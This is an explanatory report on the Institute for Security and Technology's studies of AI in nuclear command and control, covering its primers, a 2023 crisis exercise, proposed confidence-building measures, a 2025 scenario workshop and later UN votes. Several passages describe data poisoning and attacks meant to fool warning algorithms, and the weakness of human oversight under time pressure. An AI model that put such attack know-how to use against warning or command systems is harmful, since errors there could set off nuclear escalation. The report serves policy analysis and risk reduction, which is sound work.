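# The Institute for Security and Technology's work on AI, nuclear command and strategic stability

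## The institute and the nuclear command systems it studies

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a non-profit think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area that brings together engineers, officials and company leaders to work on the security effects of new technology. Part of its work concerns artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, procedures, sensors, facilities and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide on a response and direct their nuclear forces. Much of the American system dates from the Cold War. The United States is now modernising it, and its military wants the new system to use AI. IST's researchers ask whether such changes in the United States and rival states make nuclear war more or less likely, and what governments could agree on to limit the risk.

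### How IST came to the subject

*IST's Efforts in an Age of AI*, an overview of the institute's work, traces its interest in AI to 2017, when IST held a roundtable with leading developers and a workshop on AI's effects on society. In 2018, under its earlier name, Technology for Global Security, it ran two workshops with the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The organisers wanted to know which AI technologies had near-term military uses, which of those mattered for relations between nuclear powers, and whether AI could change the calculations behind deterrence. They published the results in February 2019 as *AI and the Military*.

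Nuclear command became a separate subject for the group in January 2019, when it gathered fifty NC3 specialists at Stanford for two days. It held the meeting with the Nautilus Institute and Stanford University's Preventive Defense Project, with MacArthur Foundation funding. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the discussion. It counts nine states with nuclear weapons but fourteen with NC3 systems; the difference is apparently the five NATO allies with a role in delivering American bombs. AI was one topic among many. Participants thought it might make some parts of these systems more stable while exposing others to new kinds of failure, and several warned against exaggerating its value. They worried at least as much about complexity, since large software systems can fail in ways their operators cannot foresee.

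The organisers planned 29 papers to follow. Those that IST published in 2019 include profiles of the American, Russian, Chinese, French, Indian, North Korean and Turkish systems, and others in the series cover Britain, Pakistan and Israel. IST's 2023 report also covers other countries' plans for AI. Almost all of this work relies on open sources. Hayes and colleagues concede that most NC3 researchers work outside the systems they study, so their claims have to be modest. The same limit applies to everything IST has written on the subject since.

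### What a nuclear command system has to do

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote IST's fullest public account of nuclear command systems, the July 2025 primer *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, to give workshop participants a common set of facts. They cite an estimate of more than 200 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Sylvia Mishra, IST's director of nuclear policy, puts the figure at about 204 in a *Q&A* (2025) on IST's site. Engineers have to modernise this network without ever switching it off. China can adopt new technology faster because its system is simpler and has less old hardware. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to the political leadership, which raises concern that a single strike or fault could disable those hubs.

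Every nuclear command system has to meet two demands, and strengthening one often weakens the other. Positive control means that the weapons will work when the legitimate authority orders their use. Negative control means that nobody can use them by accident or without authority. Specialists call the combination the "always/never" requirement. Hardened radios, airborne command posts and a readiness to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, serve positive control. Electronic locks on warheads and the rule that two people must act together serve negative control.

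Negative control, as Saltini and colleagues define it, omits the important case of a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm. The president has full authority to give that order, so locks and codes will not stop it. Protection against that mistake has to come from the quality of the warning and from the people who judge it.

The primer contains two different lists of what NC3 is for. Early on, its authors give five functions (situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management) and cite the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. Later they credit the same review with a function called "adaptive nuclear planning", which is not on that list. The later passage is right. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the five essential functions are:

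- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what kind it is;
- "adaptive nuclear planning";
- connecting the president and advisers so that they can confer and decide;
- taking in the president's orders and carrying them out;
- making it possible to manage and direct the forces.

The primer's early list matches, item for item, a chapter of a Pentagon handbook, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. The slip matters because the primer's argument about AI later relies partly on the word "adaptive."

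Most of the 200-odd systems also serve conventional war. Analysts call this entanglement, and it creates a danger even without AI. In a conventional war, one side might attack a satellite to cut off the other side's battlefield messages. If the satellite also carries nuclear orders, the other side may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. In a November 2019 paper for IST's series, James Acton examined how such attacks could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens through effects that nobody intended. AI could increase the entanglement if the same software comes to process data for both conventional and nuclear war.

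### A launch warning, step by step

An intercontinental missile attack may give as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. A missile from a nearby submarine leaves only a few minutes.

**Detection.** An infrared satellite picks up the heat of the rocket motor, and software compares the signal with preset thresholds. American satellites were already recognising missile plumes automatically in the 1970s. Newer pattern recognition could distinguish a launch from space debris or reflected sunlight more quickly. But it would have to be trained without data from a real nuclear attack, and it could misread an event unlike anything in its training data. An adversary might also corrupt that data in advance.

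Ground radar is then used to confirm the satellite's infrared detection. A match is strong evidence because the two sensors work on different physical principles and should not fail in the same way. If the radar finds nothing, officers have to ask whether the satellite was wrong or the radar was jammed, damaged or pointed elsewhere. AI could merge the two feeds faster and help tell warheads from decoys, but Hays worries that a faster process may outpace the sensors meant to corroborate the first signal. Also, if one model interprets both feeds, a single flaw in it can produce matching errors.

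Public sources leave it unclear how firm the two-sensor rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In the handbook chapter they cite, the U.S. Department of Defense says only that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make the assessment as credible as possible. Hays describes a formal requirement, but he says satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

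During assessment, decision-support software calculates a missile's trajectory, its likely point of impact and the time left, and checks the track against intelligence. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, then judges whether North America is under attack. AI could add forecasts of the adversary's next moves and suggest courses of action. The main risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A less obvious risk is that if software ranks the incoming reports, officers may never see one that does not fit the rest.

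**Conference.** Senior officers and officials confer in a series of calls, from a first look at the warning data to a missile attack conference that includes the president. Better data could lengthen these calls and bring in more people. AI could also simulate how the other side might react to each option. But under extreme time pressure, leaders may treat an AI recommendation as final, and the American policy of keeping a human "in the loop" does not by itself prevent that.

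**Targeting.** Planners revise the options as new intelligence arrives, for example by changing the target list when the rival has moved its mobile launchers. IST calls this adaptive targeting. AI could re-rank targets continuously, with officers reviewing each change. It could also misclassify a defensive dispersal as preparation to attack and rank the wrong targets higher.

**Order.** If the president decides to launch, he authenticates his identity, and the Pentagon's command centre sends a short coded message by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message and act in pairs. AI could steer messages around jamming or damage, but Hays points out that automatic rerouting might also unintentionally cut a key decision-maker out of the chain. The locks on the weapons are meant to slow the process, so software tuned for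 speed works against them. Bombers can still turn back after the order is sent, but nobody can disable a land-based missile in flight.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A false positive, a warning of an attack that is not happening, can lead a state to start a nuclear war while believing that it is retaliating. A false negative, a failure to detect a real attack, can deprive it of the chance to protect its leaders and forces, and if rivals come to expect such failures, deterrence weakens too. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, unless they improve the sensors or the analysis. The hope is that AI will make those improvements.

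At the 2019 meeting participants watched a demonstration of a "false positives calculator" and discussed how badly people underestimate the chance that an alarm is false. The reasoning is Bayesian: what an alarm means depends on how likely the event was beforehand. Take some invented numbers. Let the chance of a real attack on a given day be one in a million, and let a sensor catch 99 per cent of attacks but give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The probability that an alarm is real is then

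$$\frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-3}} \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand. Now add a second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first. When both sound the alarm, the probability of a real attack rises to about one half. But suppose the two share some software, so that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms shows up on the second as well. A double alarm is then real only about one time in a hundred. Most of the value of the second sensor lay in its independence.

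By the same calculation, requiring both sensors to agree roughly doubles the share of missed attacks, from one per cent to two. The calculation also shows why a crisis is so dangerous, because a leader who already puts the chance of attack at one in a thousand should raise it to close to even after a single alarm.

Past false alarms give some support to the worry about shared software. In 1979 a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a failed computer chip produced more. American nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, though in 1979 the officers who conferred on the warning did not go on to a missile attack conference. The errors arose in the computers that handled the information, not in satellites or radar, and most proposals would put AI in that same layer.

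### How much of the primer is inference

Saltini and colleagues' description of the hardware is well supported, since it draws on public documents about radars, satellites, aircraft and transmitters. Their account of where AI is used in the system, or soon will be, is less certain. They acknowledge that much of NC3 is secret, that they inferred which function some subsystems serve, and that they "connected the dots" from open sources.

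The clearest example is a Navy data link, the Network Tactical Common Data Link, which is meant to share surveillance and command information among ships, aircraft and unmanned vehicles. The primer forecasts that the link's next version will include AI, but notes that BAE Systems, the contractor, does not mention AI in its description. The forecast is only a reasonable guess about a military data system, based on the link's technical purpose, statements by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), and what the primer calls hints in the 2022 review.

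Their reading of "adaptive nuclear planning" is less well supported. They take the phrase to mark a move towards AI tools that generate and re-rank strike options in real time. But the review's list of functions contains nothing about AI, and the paper they cite for their reading dates from August 2021, more than a year before the review came out. American planners wanted flexible targeting long before modern AI; Hays finds this demand in a 1980 presidential directive.

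The primer also calls it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, and cites agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have made with the Department of Energy and its nuclear laboratories. It describes these agreements as covering laboratory research and the testing of models for nuclear risks. They are evidence that the nuclear establishment is interested in large language models, but not that anyone has put one into a warning or command system.

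Mishra goes further in the Q&A and describes AI as already present in sensors and in the processing of intelligence that feeds NC3. Hays, writing six months later, finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. Both can be right, because "AI" in this debate covers everything from decades-old signal processing to language models, and a claim about one type does not transfer well to another. IST sorted these types in a second primer in September 2025.

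### More time or less

This matters for strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for an advantage. It depends on each side's confidence that its forces, and its ability to command them, would survive an attack. A state that loses this confidence may take risky steps to protect its arsenal, such as dispersing its weapons, handing launch authority to lower commanders or preparing to fire on warning. Press (2019) traced the link between vulnerable command systems and such steps in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a paper in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly argues that a country confident of being able to retaliate has less reason to risk using AI in its nuclear forces.

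Optimists expect AI to give leaders more time. A missile's flight time is fixed, so if software can confirm or dismiss a warning two minutes sooner, the president and his advisers have two more minutes to talk. Hays accepts this, provided engineers design and operate the systems correctly.

Pessimists expect any time AI saves to disappear, because commanders may use a faster system to act earlier. According to Saltini and colleagues, STRATCOM already values AI partly because quicker decisions preserve an edge over rivals. If each side believes the other can decide and strike faster, both have reason to shorten their own deliberations. Hays warns that automated systems on opposing sides could also react to each other in ways neither government planned.

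The threat AI poses to a rival depends largely on which part of the chain uses it. A state might want its rival to have software that filters out false alarms, because that threatens nobody. But software that finds mobile missiles more quickly threatens the forces a rival counts on for retaliation, however carefully its owner keeps humans in charge. The two uses can draw on the same satellites and similar algorithms, so an outsider may be unable to tell them apart. Mishra says that nuclear-armed states understand little about how their adversaries are integrating AI. A government with so little information has to plan for the more threatening use.

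## The 2023 study for the US State Department: a crisis exercise and proposed agreements

The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance sponsored a year-long IST study of precautions that rival governments might agree on even if they know little about each other's AI. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results that February as *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*. They thought earlier writers had catalogued the weak points of nuclear command systems without asking when an adversary would attack them or how such an attack would lead to escalation. They wanted to find out why nuclear powers might adopt AI, what new openings this would give an attacker, how the risks would change as a crisis worsened, and which confidence-building measures might help. These measures are statements, practices or agreements that lower the risk of misjudgement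 between states, often without binding limits on weapons.

The team held roundtables and two workshops in the Bay Area and Washington, then ran a tabletop exercise, in which players take roles and discuss how to respond to an unfolding scenario. The participants included senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, along with AI researchers, mostly from AI safety. Everyone met under the Chatham House rule, so the study attributes nothing to named people.

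Their survey of other nuclear powers is largely conjecture from open sources. They expect China to use AI in early warning, because its military has long feared an undetected attack and Chinese companies already operate satellites that process data on board. They think Russia's Perimetr, a secretive system for ensuring retaliation, "likely" relies on AI-driven software to combine sensor readings. They found almost nothing on France, where the law lets the state keep nuclear documents secret indefinitely, and they could only speculate about possible uses in Britain. One of the two works they cite for RAMSES, a French communications network, is about an airborne research radar with the same name.

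### The BOUNDAR(ies) exercise

In the exercise, called BOUNDAR(ies), players advised a national leader on security during a crisis among four fictional countries. The design chart has four main rounds and two half-rounds. Each main round adds a more ambitious use of AI that builds on the systems from earlier rounds. Wehsener and colleagues group the players' reactions by theme, so matching reactions to rounds takes some inference.

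Round 1 introduced AI into the command system. In the half-round that followed, the adversary matched the players' system and tried to outdo it. Players soon worried that an adversary in a hurry would skip testing. They saw a case for helping it test properly, since a more reliable adversary system lowers the risk of nuclear war. But sharing too much about testing could help the adversary improve its forces. Some players wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Another suggestion was to signal to the adversary that the AI was still experimental, though a worried adversary would have little reason to believe it.

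In round 2, software merged the separate inputs into a single stream. The players' main fear was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from or works on. They feared it most when leaders depended on one system for everything. Officers may then be unable to check one report against another, as can also happen when warning sensors share software.

In Round 3, the merged stream went into an algorithm that advised the leader. Players complained that they had no comprehensive accuracy figures and could not see how the military had tested the system. Then the adversary attacked the algorithm. Some players proposed going back to the last data they trusted, but were unsure whether engineers could do that. Even a failed attack might do harm, because leaders who suspect poisoned data may ignore a true warning.

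The last round extended the system to targeting and introduced two fictional tools. Players found CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties, fairly unproblematic. DialY analysed the risk of escalation and was far more controversial. Some players thought it belonged in conventional operations, or would be useful if it also proposed ways to lower the risk.

Wehsener and colleagues do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that CasX deals mostly with physical facts. The number of deaths depends on the size of the explosion, the weather and how many people live nearby, and planners can check each of these separately. The risk of escalation depends on what a foreign leader will do next, and there is no record of past nuclear exchanges to train or test such a forecast on. DialY also bears more directly on whether to attack. Still, CasX may deserve more suspicion than it got, since a low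 casualty estimate could make a leader more willing to strike.

### How far the players trusted machine advice

The executive summary's main finding is that players discounted the AI tools' output and trusted human sources more. The fuller account of their discussions shows some disagreement. Some players argued that leaders have learned how much to doubt intelligence from human sources, but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. Several others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources.

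Part of the difficulty was that AI researchers and policymakers used the word "explainability" differently. To the researchers, it means a set of technical methods for making a model's workings understandable, and those methods were limited. Policymakers often used it to mean an expert's ability to tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. In a crisis, an official who asked whether a warning was explainable could be reassured by an expert's fluent account, although no technical method had confirmed that the model worked that way. The researchers also questioned whether the systems in the game were realistic, while the policy experts could not tell and distrusted whatever was hard to understand.

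Players were nevertheless willing to leave many of the systems switched on during the crisis to gather evidence of their reliability. Some would test a system in this way but would not use it. That distinction could be hard to maintain in practice, because an adviser who has seen a system's forecast cannot easily disregard it. A single crisis also provides very few outcomes for checking the forecasts.

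A technical expert proposed a more useful distinction, between an algorithm that generates hypotheses and one that verifies them. For example, if software flags a column of trucks as missile launchers leaving their base, officers who treat this as a hypothesis will look for other evidence, while officers who treat it as confirmation of an existing suspicion will stop looking. The software's error rate is the same either way, but an error is much more likely to reach the leader when the output is treated as confirmation. The technical participants generally found using algorithms to generate hypotheses easier to defend, though checking a hypothesis takes time that a missile warning may not allow.

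Poor calibration could reconcile the players' distrust with their worry that leaders would fall into automation bias. Leaders may reject a system when it is right and believe it when it is wrong, a possibility participants also raised.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe a case of this kind in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but said nothing because he trusted Aegis over his own judgement. Aegis eventually corrected the error, but its operators continued to rely on the first identification.

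Experiments also find both over-reliance and under-reliance on algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. That fits what IST saw. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a security setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

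Wehsener and colleagues leave open whether officials would judge AI better if they knew more about it. Horowitz and Kahn's evidence suggests that a short course could make a sceptical official too trusting of AI. However, their subjects were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and nobody has run such a test on leaders facing a nuclear warning.

### What is missing from the evidence

Wehsener and colleagues do not state how many people played. They give no figure for the gap in trust between human and machine sources, and say its size is a subject for further study. They also do not describe a comparison in which some players received the same advice from a person and others from a machine, so readers cannot tell whether players distrusted the source or thought the advice was poor.

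The authors write that the research questions behind each scenario appear below the introduction to the exercise, and that the full design documents are in the appendix. However, a chart of the rounds follows the introduction instead, and the appendix contains only the scales of proposed agreements. Nobody outside the project could rerun the game from this material or check whether the game's wording steered the players towards distrust.

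Wehsener and colleagues say that the AI researchers among the players knew the right questions to ask, and that a group of decision makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. But a president's advisers in a real crisis would be more like that second group. The researchers' questions may have made the officials more sceptical, in which case the exercise understates the danger of automation bias. The timing could have had a similar effect, because the players met no later than three months after the release of ChatGPT, and few can have had much practice in consulting a machine in ordinary language.

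The exercise is better evidence of what worries experienced people when they have to make choices than of how leaders would behave. The confusion over "explainability" is probably its most reliable result, because the organisers could observe it directly and it does not depend on the size of an effect.

### Four families of measures

Participants proposed many confidence-building measures, which the study groups into four categories. The appendix sets out twelve scales, each running from steps one official could take alone to steps that need many countries.

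| Family | An easy step | A demanding step |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on using AI in weapons and command systems | An American general rules out an AI "dead hand" that would launch by itself | Nuclear-armed countries sign an agreement |
| Safety standards and responsible use | An official promises internal testing standards for nuclear systems | Countries agree on standards and allow inspections |
| Crisis communication and response | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an AI incident | The American president calls Russia and China on a shared hotline |
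| Education and exchange of knowledge | A department arranges regular briefings by AI experts | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly |

Countries can commit with varying firmness to keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person takes part in a decision before anyone carries it out. The weakest commitment is an official's statement that every AI system related to nuclear launch will have a human in the loop, which takes little effort to make and which a successor can easily drop. A formal national declaration is harder to abandon and gives engineers a requirement to design for. Two rivals could then make the commitment to each other, an alliance could adopt it as common practice, or UN members could accept it in a consensus document. The strongest commitment is an agreement signed by several countries that requires a human in the loop.

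The multilateral agreement is narrower than the official's statement, covering "certain NC3 systems" rather than "all nuclear launch related AI systems". The study does not explain the difference, which may reflect an expectation that states would agree to less than an official would promise. It also does not say how anyone would verify the rule. Inspectors can verify missile numbers by counting, but a count of the people in a command post would not show whether they question the software. States may also interpret the rule's wording differently, a dispute that IST's 2025 workshop took up.

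Participants suggested checking software with zero-knowledge methods, which let one side prove a claim about a program without revealing the program. The other side would still need assurance that the military was running that program and no other. One AI specialist doubted that tests could ever certify a system as safe, and wanted more "red teams", groups that attack a system to find its faults.

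The third family has a different weakness, because a hotline works only if somebody answers. Shoker and colleagues, who include three of the IST report's four authors, recall that in February 2023 the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. One explanation they cite is that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for mistakes.

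### Doubts about a treaty

Wehsener and colleagues saw considerable obstacles to a full arms control regime for AI. Older agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty were failing, and the major powers did not want to restrict a technology they were still developing. A government that cannot yet tell how much military advantage AI will bring has little basis for deciding what to give up. It was also unclear whether a treaty should regulate the technology or particular uses of it. Voluntary measures avoid some of these obstacles. Shoker and colleagues note that such measures need fewer negotiating parties, risk less national credibility, and can start small and grow into formal rules.

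The authors were also unenthusiastic about an "IAEA for compute", a body that would monitor computing power as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. They thought computing power was probably the easiest part of AI to verify, and participants had suggested licensing computing firms and checking where processors end up. But the IAEA inspects some nuclear powers only at sites they volunteer, and other countries are outside the non-proliferation regime. A similar arrangement for computing power would be weakest in the states whose command systems matter most. Another practical objection, which the authors do not make, is that a program that classifies radar tracks may need far less computing power than a large language model, so limits on big computing centres might not affect it.

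UN talks on autonomous weapons, a related field, have since given some support to their pessimism. The talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue but no firm commitment, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

### What governments have done since

In October 2023 IST brought Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary who headed the State Department's arms control bureau, to a private roundtable in San Francisco with AI companies and security experts. They discussed possible arms control and confidence-building measures for AI. IST writes in *IST Hosts Convening on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that such meetings inform the department's policy, but it names no decision that resulted.

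Governments have since adopted several measures that resemble items on the scales, though no public evidence shows that they came from IST. Some of the ideas were already official policy when the report appeared. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop.

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This bilateral commitment falls roughly in the middle of IST's scale, and is notable because Wehsener and colleagues had found Beijing largely unwilling to discuss such risks. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a state could still automate the warnings and target lists on which that decision rests. Britain and France describe their own policy more broadly, as human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing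 sovereign decisions".

In October 2025, six states without nuclear weapons (Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico) proposed a UN resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the final text, the UN General Assembly (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. It also called for confidence-building measures, though its resolutions do not bind states.

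The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from Singapore, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. The nuclear subject evidently reduced support. In committee a month earlier, the nuclear text had passed by 115 votes to 8, while a broader resolution on military AI passed by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

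The resolution quotes the American, Chinese, British and French commitments to human control, so a state that voted against it did not necessarily oppose human control. But the resolution asked for more than any of those four states had promised, because its demand covers whole command systems. It also tied the matter to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers seldom accept as a basis for practical steps. On IST's scale, the result falls short of a UN consensus document, and it lacks the votes of the states that would have to carry it out.

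In June 2026 governments and outside groups met in Geneva for three days of informal talks on military AI, the first such gathering under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session, and Mexico continued to press the issue. In November its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said Mexico was promoting an initiative to keep AI from making decisions on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). A month later, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for the weapons to stay under human control (Periódico Zócalo, 2026, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*).

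## The 2025 workshop: four imagined futures for AI in nuclear command

IST ran its next large exercise in Washington on 10 April 2025 to examine how new AI in nuclear command would change strategic stability and deterrence over the following five years. Participants started from four imagined worlds of 2030 and asked how each might come about and what could go wrong in it. In the 2023 exercise, players had advised a leader through a single crisis. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded the 2025 project.

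IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) reports that sixty people attended the workshop. They included the Pentagon's director for NC3, the head of the Air Force's NC3 division, the former arms control official Rose Gottemoeller, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave opening remarks. IST names no attendees from Russia or China, although its scenarios depend heavily on what those countries do.

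### What the participants understood by AI

IST gave the participants a technical primer, which Mishra and Reiner (2025) published as *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that September. The published version cites articles from June and August, so the participants must have read an earlier draft.

Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now entering nuclear command as "narrow". Engineers build it for one kind of task, such as recognising a launch or predicting when a part will fail, and it cannot transfer what it has learned to other tasks. Some of this AI follows rules that people wrote. Missile-warning systems of this kind identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to an operator to check. The same input always produces the same output, so engineers can trace a mistake to a particular rule. Machine learning instead finds patterns in past data.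 It handles complicated signals better, but its reasoning is harder to inspect, and nuclear planners have traditionally preferred systems they can predict and verify.

The primer's best example is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to be held in separate systems, so NORAD could not see it all together. Operators can now assess threats faster, but they can check them better only if they can still consult the sensors separately, because any mistake in the combining software affects the data from every sensor.

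Mishra and Reiner write that the workshop dealt solely with narrow AI. They deliberately excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and anything beyond it. But they described the AI to participants as flexible, general tools that can plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. One participant may have been thinking of a radar classifier and another of a team of language models, and the published findings do not separate the two.

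They expected that within four to five years AI systems would reason better, be harder to deceive deliberately and perhaps plan more independently, with people still overseeing them. Teams of agents would draw up and compare courses of action in seconds. Much of the planning ability arrived early. By late 2026 commercial agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that agents able to act with little human control are entering core government functions. Resistance to deception has improved less, and this weakness remains one of the main technical reasons for keeping AI away from nuclear decisions. The gap between what agents can do and how far a commander can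 trust them under attack may therefore have widened since the workshop.

### Four worlds from two uncertainties

The workshop's designers built four imagined worlds from two uncertainties: how far states will integrate AI into nuclear command, and how strong the international norms and agreements on it will be. IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes these worlds.

| World | Use of AI | Rules | Weak point | Route to crisis |
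|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deep, including warning and decision support | Most nuclear powers sign a declaration; people oversee every stage; AI may not recommend or change target lists | Oversight may not survive a crisis with little time | Officers under pressure rely on the software's reading of a warning |
| AI Arms Race | Deep and hurried, including targeting | None | Human oversight is largely nominal | Rival systems react to each other's errors before people can step in |
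| Human-Controlled Stability | Mostly logistics, maintenance and other support | Decisions, force direction and targeting stay with people | States define "critical function" differently, and some hedge in secret | Officers come to depend on AI that has crept into intelligence work |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China; aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Some states restrain themselves; others refuse | Hastily built systems that are easy to hack or fool | A false alarm in one of the less cautious states |

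Both stable worlds begin with near-misses. In the AI Stability Zone, AI errors almost lead to nuclear use over Ukraine and Taiwan, and leaders are shocked into cooperating. In Human-Controlled Stability, AI misclassifies events during military exercises and nearly sets off real attacks. Near-misses also happen in Asymmetric Instability, but no agreement follows. The designers do not explain why near-misses lead to cooperation in one world and not in another, which is probably what a government would most want to know. In the first exercise, each group was asked to list eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for its world to emerge, but IST's published takeaways do not include those lists.

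The fourth world, Asymmetric Instability, does not fit the scheme. Two uncertainties, each with a high and a low setting, should produce one world with little AI and weak norms, but this one has uneven integration instead. The missing world may be the closest to the present. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as cybersecurity. States have not agreed on any definitions, limits or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

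A bigger limitation is that the designers made both worlds with strong norms stable and both worlds without them unstable. They also asked participants not to "fight the scenario". Participants could therefore explore how norms might fail under pressure, but they could not test whether norms bring stability. That test would have needed a world in which every state signs strict rules and one cheats, or a world without rules in which governments hold back because they distrust their own software.

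### One false alarm in two worlds

To see what difference the rules make, suppose a satellite detects a large fire near a rival's missile base and the software wrongly rates it a probable launch.

In the AI Stability Zone, the rating goes to an officer, who waits for radar to confirm it. The target list stays the same because AI is not allowed to change it. Officials may also have an agreed way to ask the other government what is happening. If the radar finds nothing, the alarm probably ends. The dangerous period is the few minutes before the radar results arrive, when a tired officer may treat the rating as a fact.

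In the AI Arms Race, the rating also feeds the software that manages targets and forces. That software reorders the target list and prompts commanders to disperse bombers and mobile launchers. The rival's software detects the movement and classifies it as preparation for an attack, so the rival raises its readiness. The first country's system now has new evidence of hostile intent. An officer looking for corroboration will find this evidence, even though the false alarm produced it.

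The first world's main protection here is the separation between the warning software and the weapons, though even there the separation is incomplete. The rules keep AI away from target lists but let it improve the readiness of forces, so a slower version of the same loop could develop.

### What the organisers reported

*AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*, which IST published in December 2025, lists three takeaways and announces working groups to continue the research. The takeaways are the organisers' summaries, and IST does not say how many participants agreed with each or whether any dissented.

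IST's first takeaway is that strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions, and that without them miscalculation and inadvertent escalation become more likely. The workshop adds little evidence for this, since its scenarios already assumed much of it. IST also concluded that policymakers, officers and engineers urgently need war games designed for AI in nuclear command, to test decision-support tools under stress. That conclusion is reasonable given the workshop's limits, because a day of discussion cannot show how people use a tool when they are frightened and short of time.

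The last takeaway is that no existing framework credibly covers certifying and verifying AI in military systems, let alone nuclear ones. This is probably the strongest of the three, since the participants included people who would probably know of such a framework. It also undermines the AI Stability Zone, whose designers assumed that zero-knowledge proofs would show whether states were complying.

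*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that a roundtable of more than 60 specialists in February 2026 reached a similar view: testing and norms lagged behind new uses of AI. The specialists added that the danger varies greatly with the use, from fairly low in research to extreme in advice on decisions. The two meetings drew on similar professional circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

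Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, said in April that "acquisitions cannot keep up with innovation" and that the people who operate nuclear command systems are reluctant to add powerful new tools because they doubt the quality of the data. He still expected AI to "seep into" many parts of the system, including warning, merging intelligence, routing messages and drafting options.

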